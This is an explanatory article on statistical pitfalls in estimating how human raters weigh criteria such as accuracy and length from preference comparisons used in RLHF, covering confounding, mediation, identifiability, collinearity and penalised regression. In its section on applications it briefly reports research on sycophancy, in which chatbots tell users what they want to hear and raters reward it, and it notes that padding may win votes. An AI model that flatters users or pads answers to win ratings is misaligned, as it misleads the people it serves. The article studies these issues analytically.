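# Confounding and identifiability when estimating criterion weights from preference data

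## How criterion weights are estimated from preference comparisons

When people compare two answers from an AI system, they usually weigh several criteria at once. They want the answer to be correct, and they may also want it to be cautious or care about its length. A criterion weight is a number for how much a difference on one criterion shifts the choice. Researchers estimate these weights by regression. They measure the answers in a large set of comparisons and find the weights that best account for people's choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) links this method to policy capturing, an older practice in psychology of inferring how a judge weighs cues from the judge's repeated verdicts.

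Preference comparisons are plentiful because developers collect them to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a preference model to predict which response people will choose, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the model scores highly. The preference model gives only a score, and criterion weights are an attempt to explain it.

A regression can return weights that do not describe the raters, either because of confounding or because the weights are not identifiable. A confounder influences both the property under study and the choice, so the two move together even if neither affects the other. A weight is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely, and some weights are not identifiable.

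### From a choice to a regression

A criterion is a standard a rater uses to judge responses, such as accuracy. An attribute is a property of the response that someone can measure or change, such as word count. The regression includes only attributes, so the analyst has to find an attribute to represent each criterion.

Take a single comparison. A prompt goes to one or more language models and two responses come back, A and B. A rater reads both and picks one. Then someone records the attributes of each response: a formula counts the words, and a person or (more often now) another language model grades the accuracy on a scale. These recorded values are the attribute labels. Subtracting B's labels from A's leaves a list of differences, one entry for each attribute. The analyst repeats this for thousands of comparisons and fits a logistic regression of the choices on the differences:

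P(A over B) = σ( Σₖ wₖ (aₖ − bₖ) )

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the rater picks A. The subscript k runs over the attributes, aₖ and bₖ are the labels of A and B on attribute k, and wₖ is the weight of that attribute. The sum is the index, which the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. An index of zero gives 50%, a large positive index gives a probability near 100%, and a large negative index gives one near 0%. Fitting means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

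Suppose A is one accuracy point better than B and 180 words shorter. Let the weights be 0.9 per accuracy point and 0.4 per 100 words, so this rater likes both accuracy and length. The index is 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1.8) = 0.18, and the rater chooses A 54.5% of the time. The ratio of the two weights shows that one accuracy point is worth 225 words, so if A were 225 words shorter than B, the rater would be choosing at random.

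Statisticians call this a Bradley–Terry model. In its original use, each competitor has a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths. Chatbot leaderboards are a familiar example, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows how to write their scores as a logistic regression. When the model is used to estimate criterion weights, each response's strength is the weighted sum of its attributes.

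The formula has no intercept, so swapping the labels A and B changes only which label wins. If raters tend to pick the option on the left, an intercept can account for this. The procedure also works for language models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recovers the weights behind a model's choices with an intercept-free regression, after dividing each difference by the attribute's range. It fits the probability the model gave to each option, because a choice made at 98% carries more information than one made at 52%.

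### The data

Most analyses use observational preference data, meaning comparisons in which nobody set the attributes of the responses by design. The analyst measured those attributes after the models had written the responses.

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), is the most heavily used dataset of this kind. Each item holds a prompt, two model responses and a crowdworker's choice. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. Workers picked the more helpful response in one task, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmless response. The meaning of "preferred" therefore depends on which half of the data an analyst uses.

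*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 68,371 scored responses from 1,500 participants in 8,011 conversations, and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants scored each response with a slider, so an analyst can model either the score itself or only which response came top. The choice affects the estimated coefficients. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) modelled both outcomes using the same labels. Toxicity had a positive coefficient (0.73) for coming top and a negative one (−0.66) for the score. The positive coefficient had a wide interval and came from conversations about controversial topics, but the same people rated the same responses in both cases.

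*UltraFeedback* (2023) uses a language model, GPT-4, as the rater. The prompts printed in the paper ask it to grade four completions on one aspect at a time, for instance from 1 to 5 on how well each follows the instruction. A regression on these grades recovers GPT-4's weights. These may resemble human weights, but showing this would require separate evidence.

### The regression in use

The best-known application concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human raters reward it. They drew 15,000 comparisons at random from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and asked GPT-4, among other things, which response in each pair was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the user's stated beliefs. Each answer became a label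 of +1, −1 or 0, with 0 for a tie. (The main text gives 23 attributes, but the appendix lists 24 questions.) No question covers length directly, though one is about which response is more concise and focused.

Their regression is Bayesian, with a prior that favors weights close to zero. On held-out comparisons it predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, against about 72% for a preference model with 52 billion parameters, which is impressive for two dozen coarse labels. The individual weights are small, though. With everything else tied, having more of one attribute changed the probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive attributes, and truthfulness also raised the chance of being preferred.

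Sharma and colleagues asked separately about agreement with the views a user states and agreement with the views a user implies, but they report only the combined effect because the "individual effects may be unreliable due to collinearity". They were more confident in their other results. Refitting on six subsets that each left out a sixth of the data gave consistent trends, and so did hiding one attribute at a time, although in some of these runs authoritativeness overtook agreement as the strongest predictor. Hiding attributes is a useful test, but it covers only those that someone thought to have GPT-4 label.

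Other researchers have turned the regression into a preference model in its own right. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 attributes, such as factuality and readability, and added length as a fourteenth. They rescaled every score to have mean 0 and variance 1, took differences, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They ran the whole procedure twice, once with GPT-3.5 doing the scoring and once with the smaller Flan-T5. The weights for HH-RLHF include these:

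| Attribute | Weight, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight, Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Takes context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent, except for a few attributes. Factuality, detail and length are consistent across the two columns, but helpfulness falls from first place to ninth, and the weight on readability changes sign. Both columns use the same human choices, so the difference comes from the labels.

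This hardly matters for their purpose, because quite different weights can select good responses. They wanted a preference model that is hard to game, and they judged it by the responses it selects. Another language model, Claude 2, compared responses on HH-RLHF. Those picked by the compositional model beat unselected ones 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 scores and 74% with Flan-T5 scores, against 59% for a conventional preference model. The difference in weights does matter to someone who wants to know how much raters care about readability, because the table contains two answers and no way to choose between them.

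The researchers in both of these projects chose the attributes in advance, so they could not find a preference for any attribute they had left out. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues derived the attributes from the data instead. They converted each response into an embedding, a vector of numbers that encodes its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active components. Theirs had 32 components, of which about four were active for any given pair. A language model wrote a short description of each component, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs where that component was strongly active. The researchers kept a description only if labels based on it correlated with the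 component on new pairs.

Unlike the earlier regressions, the next one, by Movva and colleagues, fits one attribute at a time and holds only the difference in word count constant. Its coefficient for jokes is therefore the association between jokes and winning at equal length, and it includes whatever else tends to accompany jokes. In the regression of Sharma and colleagues, the coefficient for being funny holds some twenty other attributes constant. Both coefficients are weights, but they need not agree. They also have different units, since one is measured per step from a tie to "more" and the other per standard deviation.

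Across seven datasets, the weight on the same attribute was often positive in one dataset and negative in another. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone predicted wins on LMArena but was the strongest negative predictor in PRISM. The prompts and responses also differ between datasets, so these reversals are not enough to show that the raters have opposite tastes. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the attributes cause the choices. They also removed most prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, so their results have little bearing on how raters weigh accuracy.

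### Why people want the weights

One reason to estimate criterion weights is to see how raters resolve conflicting instructions. A developer may ask for answers that are accurate and brief, or helpful and harmless, without saying what to do when the two conflict. Raters then decide case by case, and the weights summarise their decisions. Movva and colleagues estimate that in HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points, while on LMArena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets is therefore training on preferences both for and against refusal.

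That finding also shows how weights can help audit data. When the researchers looked at the LMArena comparisons behind the figure, they found many in which one response properly refused a toxic request and the voter chose the other. They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 strongest cases and retrained a preference model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. The researchers used the weight only to find comparisons worth reading, so the audit did not depend on interpreting the weight causally.

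Personalisation is more demanding because it needs weights for each individual. Movva and colleagues found that raters in the Community Alignment dataset disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most favoured lists, but an estimated 18% favoured paragraphs. Giving each rater a separate weight for this attribute improved predictions slightly. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes the inferred preferences in plain language so that users can inspect and correct them. In two experiments with about 450 participants each, these corrections made the predictions more accurate. However, users can correct a weight only if it measures the preference described, and accurate predictions do not guarantee that it does.

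### Too little data, and data that cannot answer

An estimated weight can be wrong because the sample is small. With few comparisons, the weights depend heavily on which responses happened to win, and another sample would give different weights. This is sampling error, and quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves it. It is a serious problem for individual weights, which Chen and colleagues could estimate only poorly from a median of six conversations per person. It is often minor for pooled weights. Go and colleagues trained pairs of compositional models on separate halves of their data and found that the two agreed closely once they had more than about 500 comparisons.

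Agreement between two halves of a dataset shows that the sample is large enough, but not that the weights are right, because both halves share any flaw in the whole. Suppose that in every pair the more accurate response is longer by exactly 100 words for each accuracy point. With the weights from the earlier example, each point then adds 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 to the index. Weights of 1.3 for accuracy and 0 for length would predict the same choices, and so would 0.2 and 1.1. Even a billion such comparisons would determine only the sum of the weights and not how it is split between accuracy and length, so the weights are not identifiable.

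The software may not flag the problem. A regression with a mild penalty on the squared weights would return 0.65 for each weight, but this result would come from the penalty rather than the raters' preferences.

Identification also fails when an attribute never varies within a pair. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values. If the two responses to each prompt are either both secular or both traditional, the difference is always zero and the dataset contains no information about that preference. The Bradley–Terry model has a harmless version of the same problem. Adding a constant to every competitor's strength doesn't change the differences between them or the model's predictions, which is why analysts fix one strength at zero. This convention loses no information because only the differences have meaning, but no convention can determine how much of the 1.3 belongs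 to accuracy.

Real datasets are rarely so extreme, which makes their errors harder to notice. If accurate responses tend to be long, few pairs separate accuracy from length, and both weights become unstable. If raters reward clear structure and nobody has measured it, the weight for length absorbs some of its effect. Raters who ask harder questions may receive longer answers and also judge more strictly, so the weight for length partly reflects who was asking. If a labeller mistakes confident prose for correct prose, the weight reported for accuracy is actually a weight for confidence. If people like longer answers only up to a point, a single weight for length averages the range where they prefer more length with the range where they prefer less. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would stabilize the weights that correlation made unstable, but it would leave the other errors in place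 and make the biased estimates look more precise.

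## What an estimated weight can mean, and what would identify it

An estimate is biased only relative to the quantity the analyst wanted to know, which statisticians call the estimand. Researchers who work with preference data often leave the estimand unstated and report "the weight" of length, a phrase with at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of a weight

The weight on length may be a predictive association, the extent to which longer responses win in the data for whatever reason. It may be a total effect, how much the choice shifts when someone lengthens a response and its other attributes change as they usually do with length. It may be a direct effect, how much the choice shifts when length changes and every other attribute stays the same, which in practice means padding. Or it may be the importance the rater consciously gives to length.

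Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. Response A has 300 words and response B has 100, and A scores two points higher for accuracy. As in the earlier example, the rater adds 0.9 to the index for each accuracy point, but this rater also dislikes long answers and subtracts 0.2 per 100 words. The index for A over B is 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, so the rater chooses A 80% of the time. An analyst who had only pairs like this one and recorded only length would attribute the whole 1.4 to the extra 200 words.

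However, one of the two accuracy points comes from A having been written by a stronger model, and the other comes from an exception that B leaves out for lack of room. If the model that wrote B had written 300 words, it would have included the exception, and the longer version would beat B with an index of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If it had filled the extra space with repetition, the longer version would lose, with an index of −0.4. The rater believes that length makes no difference to her.

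| Meaning of the weight | What it compares | Index per 100 words | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive association | A with B, as they occur in the data | +0.70 | 80% |
| Total effect | B with a fuller B by the same model | +0.25 | 62% |
| Direct effect | B with a padded B | −0.20 | 40% |
| Conscious importance | Nothing; the rater reports it | "None" | – |

The association is enough to predict votes on more pairs of the same kind. A developer considering training a chatbot to write longer answers needs the total effect, and one who worries that padding will win votes needs the direct effect.

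Published results often fit more than one reading. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* asked people what they valued in AI responses and compared their answers with their ratings. Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest association with ratings. One standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more rating points, while lists and headings went with 1.93. The comparison held the prompt and the producing model constant, which rules out the stronger-model explanation in the example, but longer responses could still have been more accurate. The ratings also don't show whether participants knew that they favoured length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and calls this a verbosity bias because preference did not track safety. This finding is an association, so it does not establish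 the direct effect that "bias" suggests. The extra words may have carried something that raters valued and the safety measures did not cover.

### Potential outcomes and a causal diagram

The total and direct effects both involve comparing B with a longer B, and nobody recorded that comparison. The potential outcomes framework is a way to write down such comparisons. In medicine, it assigns each patient one outcome with a drug and another without it, although doctors see only one of the two.

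In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the framework to preference data. The treatment is the full text the rater reads, which consists of a prompt x and two responses, y and y′. The potential outcome L(x; y, y′) is 1 if the rater would pick y after reading that text and 0 if they would pick y′. Every rater has such a value for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the data contain only the values for texts the rater saw. The average over all raters, E[L(x; y, y′)], is the share who would pick y.

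A causal diagram shows what influences what. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. In a diagram for preference data, arrows run to each response from the prompt and from the response generator, which is the language model with its settings and instructions. The response determines its attributes, such as length and accuracy. Arrows run from these attributes, and from the rater's expertise and aims, to the reward, which is the value the rater privately attaches to the response. The difference between the two responses' rewards drives the choice. When raters write their own prompts, an arrow also runs from the rater to the prompt, creating a second connection between the texts and the choice.

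### Three assumptions about the data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three assumptions under which recorded choices reveal the potential outcomes.

Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one this rater would make on seeing these texts, or L = L(X; Y, Y′), where X, Y and Y′ are what the rater actually saw. This assumption is nearly trivial for preference data, but it fails if the dataset stores a full response when the interface had cut it short. It also fails if some raters knew which company's model had written each response, because their choices could then depend on more than the texts.

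Unconfoundedness means that the texts people see are independent of the choices they would make. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this condition concerns who rates the texts, not what the texts contain. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive complex answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do. The people who rate jargon are therefore unusually fond of it, and their choices overstate its appeal to everyone else. If the data record who is an expert, the analyst can compare choices within each group, and the assumption has to hold only within groups. Randomly assigning texts to raters also solves the problem. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, point out that this is common practice with hired annotators and that it removes confounding from outside the text. Random assignment does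 not separate the effects of attributes that occur together within the text.

Positivity, or overlap, means that every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of reaching a rater. An analyst who compares within groups needs this to hold for each group.

From these assumptions it follows that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is the share of all raters who would pick y, and the right side is the share who did pick it among those who saw the pair. Unconfoundedness means that the raters who saw the pair would choose, on average, as everyone else would. Positivity ensures that some raters saw the pair, and consistency means that their recorded choices are their potential choices. Under these assumptions, if 70% of the raters who saw the pair picked y, then 70% of all raters would pick it.

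### From whole responses to attributes

That result concerns whole texts. It supports a claim comparing A with B, but not one about the effect of length, because A and B also differ in other ways. It also has little practical use, since there are far too many possible texts for positivity to hold, and often only one person rates a given pair.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that texts affect the reward only through a limited set of latent features, which they call latent sufficiency. Some features depend on the prompt alone, such as its topic or the type of task. Others describe the response as an answer to that prompt, such as its factual correctness, length and style. Under latent sufficiency, two responses to the same prompt with the same features must be worth the same to a given rater, however different their wording. They also assume latent positivity, which means that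 every combination of prompt features and response features can occur in the data.

These two replace positivity for whole texts, while consistency and unconfoundedness stay as they were. The result becomes

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | features of x, features of y, features of y′]

An analyst can now predict the choice between two responses that nobody has rated by looking at how people chose between other responses with the same features. Sufficiency justifies this substitution, and latent positivity ensures that there are such responses to use.

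Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. Sufficiency requires the analyst to measure every feature that affects the reward, and missing one causes omitted-variable bias. Latent positivity requires, for instance, some answers that are both complete and succinct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that such answers are rare because complete answers usually need more words. In their experiments, reward models did worse on new data when two features had been strongly correlated in training, even though every combination remained possible.

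They describe their assumptions as sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, a logistic regression with constant weights doesn't require every combination of attribute differences to occur in the data. It requires only that no attribute's difference be an exact linear combination of the others. Its predictions for combinations that never occur come from the formula, so they are only as trustworthy as the formula.

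To isolate one feature, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Their version is the probability that a response with the feature beats one without it when all other features match, averaged over the possible values of those other features. A value of 50% means no effect. The analyst has to decide how much each combination of the other features counts in the average, and this choice can change the result. Since the other features match, the AMCE measures a direct effect, like the 40% for padding in the table. Estimating a total effect also requires knowing how the other features change when someone makes a response longer.

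### Why only differences are identifiable

Even unlimited data that met all these assumptions would not reveal how much a rater values a response in absolute terms. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards:

P(y over y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes no prediction, just as with the strengths of competitors. The constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and it cancels. So r(x, y) and r(x, y) + h(x) give the same predictions for any function h of the prompt. The difference in reward between the two responses is identifiable, because the formula can be solved for it once we know how often raters pick each response. If 80% of raters pick y, the difference is ln(0.80 / 0.20), or about 1.39.

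The comparisons therefore contain no information on whether a good answer to a medical question is worth more than a good poem. They also cannot be used to estimate a weight for anything that belongs to the prompt alone, such as its topic. A topic can still change the weight of another criterion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect the best level of conciseness to be higher for summaries than for creative writing, and such a preference shows up in the differences.

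### Confounders and mediators

Suppose the analyst instead wants the total effect of length in the painkiller example, which is 0.25 per 100 words. The raw association is 0.70. The stronger model writes longer and more accurate responses, so which model wrote a response confounds the effect of length on choice. Comparing only responses from the same model removes this confounding and lowers the estimate to 0.25.

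Adjusting for accuracy as well lowers the estimate to −0.20. Accuracy is a mediator here, because the extra words add the missing exception and the rater prefers the response because of it. Holding accuracy constant excludes that benefit, so −0.20 is a correct estimate of the effect of padding alone, but not of the total effect of the extra words.

Both adjustments add a column to the regression, so they look the same in the software. They differ in the direction of causation, which can run either way between length and content, and the same table of data could come from either process. If someone instructs a model to write 300 words, the model has to add content to reach that length, so length affects content. If a model determines its content first and then uses as many words as it needs, content affects length. Content is then a confounder, and the analyst has to adjust for it even to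 estimate the total effect of length.

How much information the extra words carry has to be measured. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models received a stored note that the user liked short answers. With the note, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank from 478 words to 84. The share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%, and the share of optional items fell from 45% to 23%. The model partly protected the important content, but a rater who preferred its longer answers could well have been rewarding the decision-critical items that the short ones lacked.

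*JudgmentBench* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate length from quality. In its original human comparisons, the longer output was the higher-quality one 99.3% of the time. The researchers then generated new outputs to reverse the difference in length and asked returning annotators to judge again. They concluded that their analysis "does not identify length bias separately from substantive quality". Changing an output's length may also change its content.

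The same distinction matters when length is a by-product of some other change. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) treats length as a mediator, not a confounder, because giving the model a persona made its responses longer. The persona also made the model worse at avoiding fabrication, but this decline disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. The decline is still a real effect of the persona, since the persona produced the extra length and users would still get the worse answers. For instruction-following, the persona cut the odds of success to about an eighth, and adjusting for length barely changed the odds ratio (from 0.124 to 0.127), so verbosity explains little of that loss.

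One alternative to adjusting for length is to assign it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines why training a model's style changed how often it made required disclosures. The paper treats adjustment for length as an over-correction, because the training itself had altered length. The models were instead told to aim for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and these assigned lengths reproduced most of the gap in disclosures. The paper notes that length is therefore sufficient to produce most of the gap, but that this does not establish that the training worked through length.

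### One regression, several kinds of effect

Regressions of preference data usually include many attributes and report all the weights in one table. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why it is a mistake to interpret such weights as quantities of the same kind, as readers naturally do. The name comes from medical papers, where Table 1 typically describes the patients and Table 2 often lists the adjusted effects.

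Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the regression includes them along with HIV status. If the diagram is right, the coefficient for HIV is its total effect. The coefficient for smoking is only a direct effect, because smoking may raise the risk of infection, and a regression that holds HIV status constant leaves out any harm smoking does by that route. The coefficient for age is also a direct effect, and it leaves out whatever age does through smoking or infection.

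The painkiller example has the same structure, with the generator in place of age, length in place of smoking, and accuracy in place of HIV. A regression on all three would give accuracy a weight of 0.9, which is its total effect, and length a weight of −0.2, which is only its direct effect. The generator would get a weight of zero, even though the stronger model beats the weaker one 80% of the time. Anyone who read that zero as a total effect would wrongly conclude that the choice of model makes no difference.

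Confounding can also bias some weights more than others. Suppose raters like clear structure, which nobody has measured, and headings and summaries make responses longer. Suppose also that structure affects accuracy only through length. Structure then doesn't confound the weight for accuracy, because the regression holds length constant and so blocks the path from structure to accuracy. The weight for length, however, combines the effects of length and structure. The weight for the generator is also biased. If a terse model and a wordy model produce responses of equal length, the terse one probably used more headings and summaries, so holding length constant creates an association between generator and structure that was not there before. Westreich and Greenland describe the same problem for the age coefficient in their study.

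*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes the problem to using a single model, which applies the same adjustments to every variable even though different variables need different ones. The remedy is a separate regression for each total effect. In the example, the regression for length would include the generator and leave out accuracy, while the regression for accuracy would include both length and the generator. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page from the makers of the causal-diagram tool DAGitty, advises interpreting at most one coefficient per regression as a total effect.

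Comparing weights across such regressions takes some care because adding an attribute that affects preferences to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients, even if that attribute is unrelated to the others. Westreich and Greenland avoid this by assuming a rare outcome, but that assumption fails in preference data, where each response wins about half the time.

The weights that Go and colleagues reported for HH-RLHF are open to the fallacy. Their regression includes both factuality and helpfulness. Being factual presumably makes an answer more helpful, and if so, the weight of 0.187 for factuality leaves out the part of its effect on raters' preferences that comes through helpfulness. The weight may therefore greatly understate what raters would lose if the facts were wrong. Length and "enough detail" overlap in the same way.

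### "Change only helpfulness"

For every effect discussed so far, we have assumed that somebody could, at least in principle, change the attribute, but it is unclear what changing some attributes would involve. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates effects by having a language model rewrite responses. It compares two possible instructions, one for a more helpful response and one for a more helpful response that provides additional relevant information or clarification. The instructions lead to different rewrites, so the estimated effects are effects of different changes, although a table would label both "helpfulness".

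Epidemiologists have debated this problem for years in the case of obesity. Hernán and Taubman objected that "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no definite meaning, because losing weight through diet or through exercise may have different consequences even at the same final body mass index. *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) treats this as a question of consistency, which is one of the conditions for interpreting an estimate as a causal effect. Similarly, a writer can make an AI response more helpful by correcting an error, adding steps or anticipating the next question. Raters may value these changes differently, in which case helpfulness has no single effect.

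*Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) defends the disputed effects. Nobody can change a tyre's pressure without changing its temperature, its volume or the amount of air, yet it makes sense to ask how pressure affects the ride. For Pearl, the effect of a state is what would follow from a minimal change that produced the state and left everything else as it was, however people produce it in practice. This reply works fairly well for texts in one respect, because a rater who sees only the finished response cannot be influenced by how it was produced.

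It works less well for helpfulness, because a response has no helpfulness apart from its content, clarity and relevance, so its helpfulness can't change while those stay the same. Pearl allows that an incompletely specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", has a range of effects instead of one, and "make it more helpful" seems to be such an action. Latent sufficiency has the same problem, because it requires a rater to value responses with the same features equally, and a rater may value two responses with equal helpfulness scores differently.

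Length is a somewhat safer criterion because anyone can count words, but its weight is still ambiguous. Adding 200 words to a response without adding facts lowers the number of facts per word, and keeping that number the same requires adding facts. Length therefore can't be changed alone, and even a "direct effect of length" depends on whether the analyst holds constant the number of facts or the number of facts per word.

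Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, so they make the instruction specify the intervention as clearly as possible, then read the rewrites to check that the intended attribute changed. The resulting estimate is specific to that instruction, so two teams that use different instructions can report different effects of helpfulness without either making an error.

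## Correlated attributes

Accurate responses tend to be long because stating exceptions and qualifications takes words. A regression can separate the weight on accuracy from the weight on length only by using comparisons in which the more accurate response is not also the longer one.

In the earlier example, every accuracy point came with exactly 100 extra words, so no comparison varied one attribute without the other, and only the sum of the weights was identifiable. The same problem arises whenever one attribute is an exact linear combination of others, and analysts can cause it themselves. Suppose a regression includes the logarithms of the word count, the sentence count and the average sentence length. The first logarithm is always the sum of the other two, so adding 0.5 to its weight and subtracting 0.5 from each of the other weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Dropping one of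 the three attributes solves the computational problem but changes what the remaining weights mean.

### What partial correlation costs

The correlation that matters is ρ, the correlation across pairs between the difference in accuracy and the difference in length. If hard prompts make both A and B longer and less accurate, that effect mostly cancels in the differences.

Suppose both differences have a standard deviation of 1. In an ordinary linear regression with n comparisons, the variance of either estimated weight is

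Var(ŵ) = s² / ( n (1 − ρ²) )

where s² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in accuracy that length does not predict. Only this share helps to estimate the weight on accuracy, because in the rest of the variation accuracy and length move together. Statisticians call 1/(1 − ρ²) the variance inflation factor.

| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | 10,000 comparisons are worth |
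|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 9,100 |
| 0.63 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 | 200 |

Suppose an attribute's true weight is 0.3 and uncorrelated data would estimate it with a standard error of 0.05. If that attribute has a correlation of 0.99 with another, the standard error rises to 0.35, and about one sample in five would give the weight the wrong sign.

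The errors in the two weights also offset each other. A sample that overstates the weight on accuracy will usually understate the weight on length. The sum of the weights therefore stays precise. Compared with uncorrelated attributes, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance of the sum by about half but makes the variance of the difference between the weights ten times as large. Such data can show fairly precisely how much raters like responses that are both accurate and long, but not which of the two properties they like.

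With more than two attributes, R² replaces ρ². R² is the share of variation in one attribute that all the others jointly predict. A table of pairwise correlations may not reveal a high R². For example, if length were the sum of four uncorrelated parts with equal variance, such as facts, examples, caveats and headings, its correlation with each part would be only 0.5, but the four together would determine it completely.

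For logistic regression the formula is an approximation, since comparisons with a nearly certain winner carry little information. In either kind of regression, correlation between measured attributes widens the intervals around the weights but does not bias the weights if the model is right. An analyst who reports those intervals will show that the data can't separate the attributes' effects. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they declined to report separate effects for agreeing with stated and with implied views.

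### How strongly real attributes are correlated

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between the grades for truthfulness and for following instructions in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 gave both grades, so some of the correlation may come from the grader. Taken at face value, the correlation reduces the precision of the estimated weights as much as losing about 40% of the data would.

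Oh et al. (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, examined a longer list of attributes. They had language models write five responses to each prompt, meant to earn scores from 1 to 5, and split the responses into atomic facts (short, self-contained statements). In summaries of Reddit posts, length was strongly correlated with the number of facts, and the number of facts with the share of the original post that the summary covered. In answers to questions, length, the number of facts and helpfulness (the share of facts that add useful information) rose together. The pattern was broadly the same for the three models they report. Asking for better and worse versions may have strengthened these correlations, but some are almost unavoidable, since each additional fact takes words and can cover more of the post.

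Oh and colleagues also measured how well each attribute alone agrees with human choices. Their score is the number of pairs in which the preferred response has more of the attribute, minus the number in which it has less, divided by the total number of pairs. For summaries, the scores were 0.328 for the number of facts, 0.274 for coverage and 0.257 for length. People therefore preferred the summary with more facts about 66% of the time, the one with more coverage about 64%, and the longer one about 63%.

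Scoring each attribute separately avoids the inflated variance, but each score then includes the effects of attributes correlated with it. If the rated summaries have the same correlations as the generated ones, a single preference for coverage could explain all three win rates. Adding the scores would be a mistake, as would concluding from 0.328 and 0.257 that people care somewhat more about facts than about length.

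### Penalties settle the split by convention

Many analysts respond to unstable weights by penalising large ones. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. Both usually improve predictions when attributes are correlated, but they do so by favouring some weights over others for reasons that do not come from the raters.

The mild penalty in the earlier example was a ridge penalty, which split the combined weight of 1.3 equally because 0.65² + 0.65² is smaller than the sum of squares for any other split. That result depends on the units. If the analyst measures length in single words, a tiny weight per word is enough to explain the choices, so the penalty on it is negligible and ridge assigns almost all of the 1.3 to length. If the analyst measures length in thousands of words, ridge assigns 99% of it to accuracy. Standardising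 the attributes first restores the equal split, but that choice of scale is also a convention.

In the standardised case, the lasso penalty is the same for splits such as 1.3 + 0 and 0.65 + 0.65, which have the same sum, so the split returned depends on the algorithm. When the correlation is high but imperfect, the lasso often keeps one attribute and sets the other's weight to zero, and a new sample can change which one it keeps. A zero from the lasso is therefore weak evidence that raters ignore an attribute.

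Penalties also distort how weight is split between partially correlated attributes. Suppose the true weights in a linear regression are 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for length, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.9. A ridge penalty that shrinks the sum of the weights by only 5% shrinks their difference by half. The estimates become 0.72 and 0.42, and the ratio between them falls from 3 to 1.7. More data will not correct this if the penalty grows in proportion to the sample. The Bayesian prior of Sharma and colleagues and the penalty of Go and colleagues both pull weights toward zero in a similar way, so their splits between closely related attributes, such as length and "enough detail", partly reflect the prior or penalty used.

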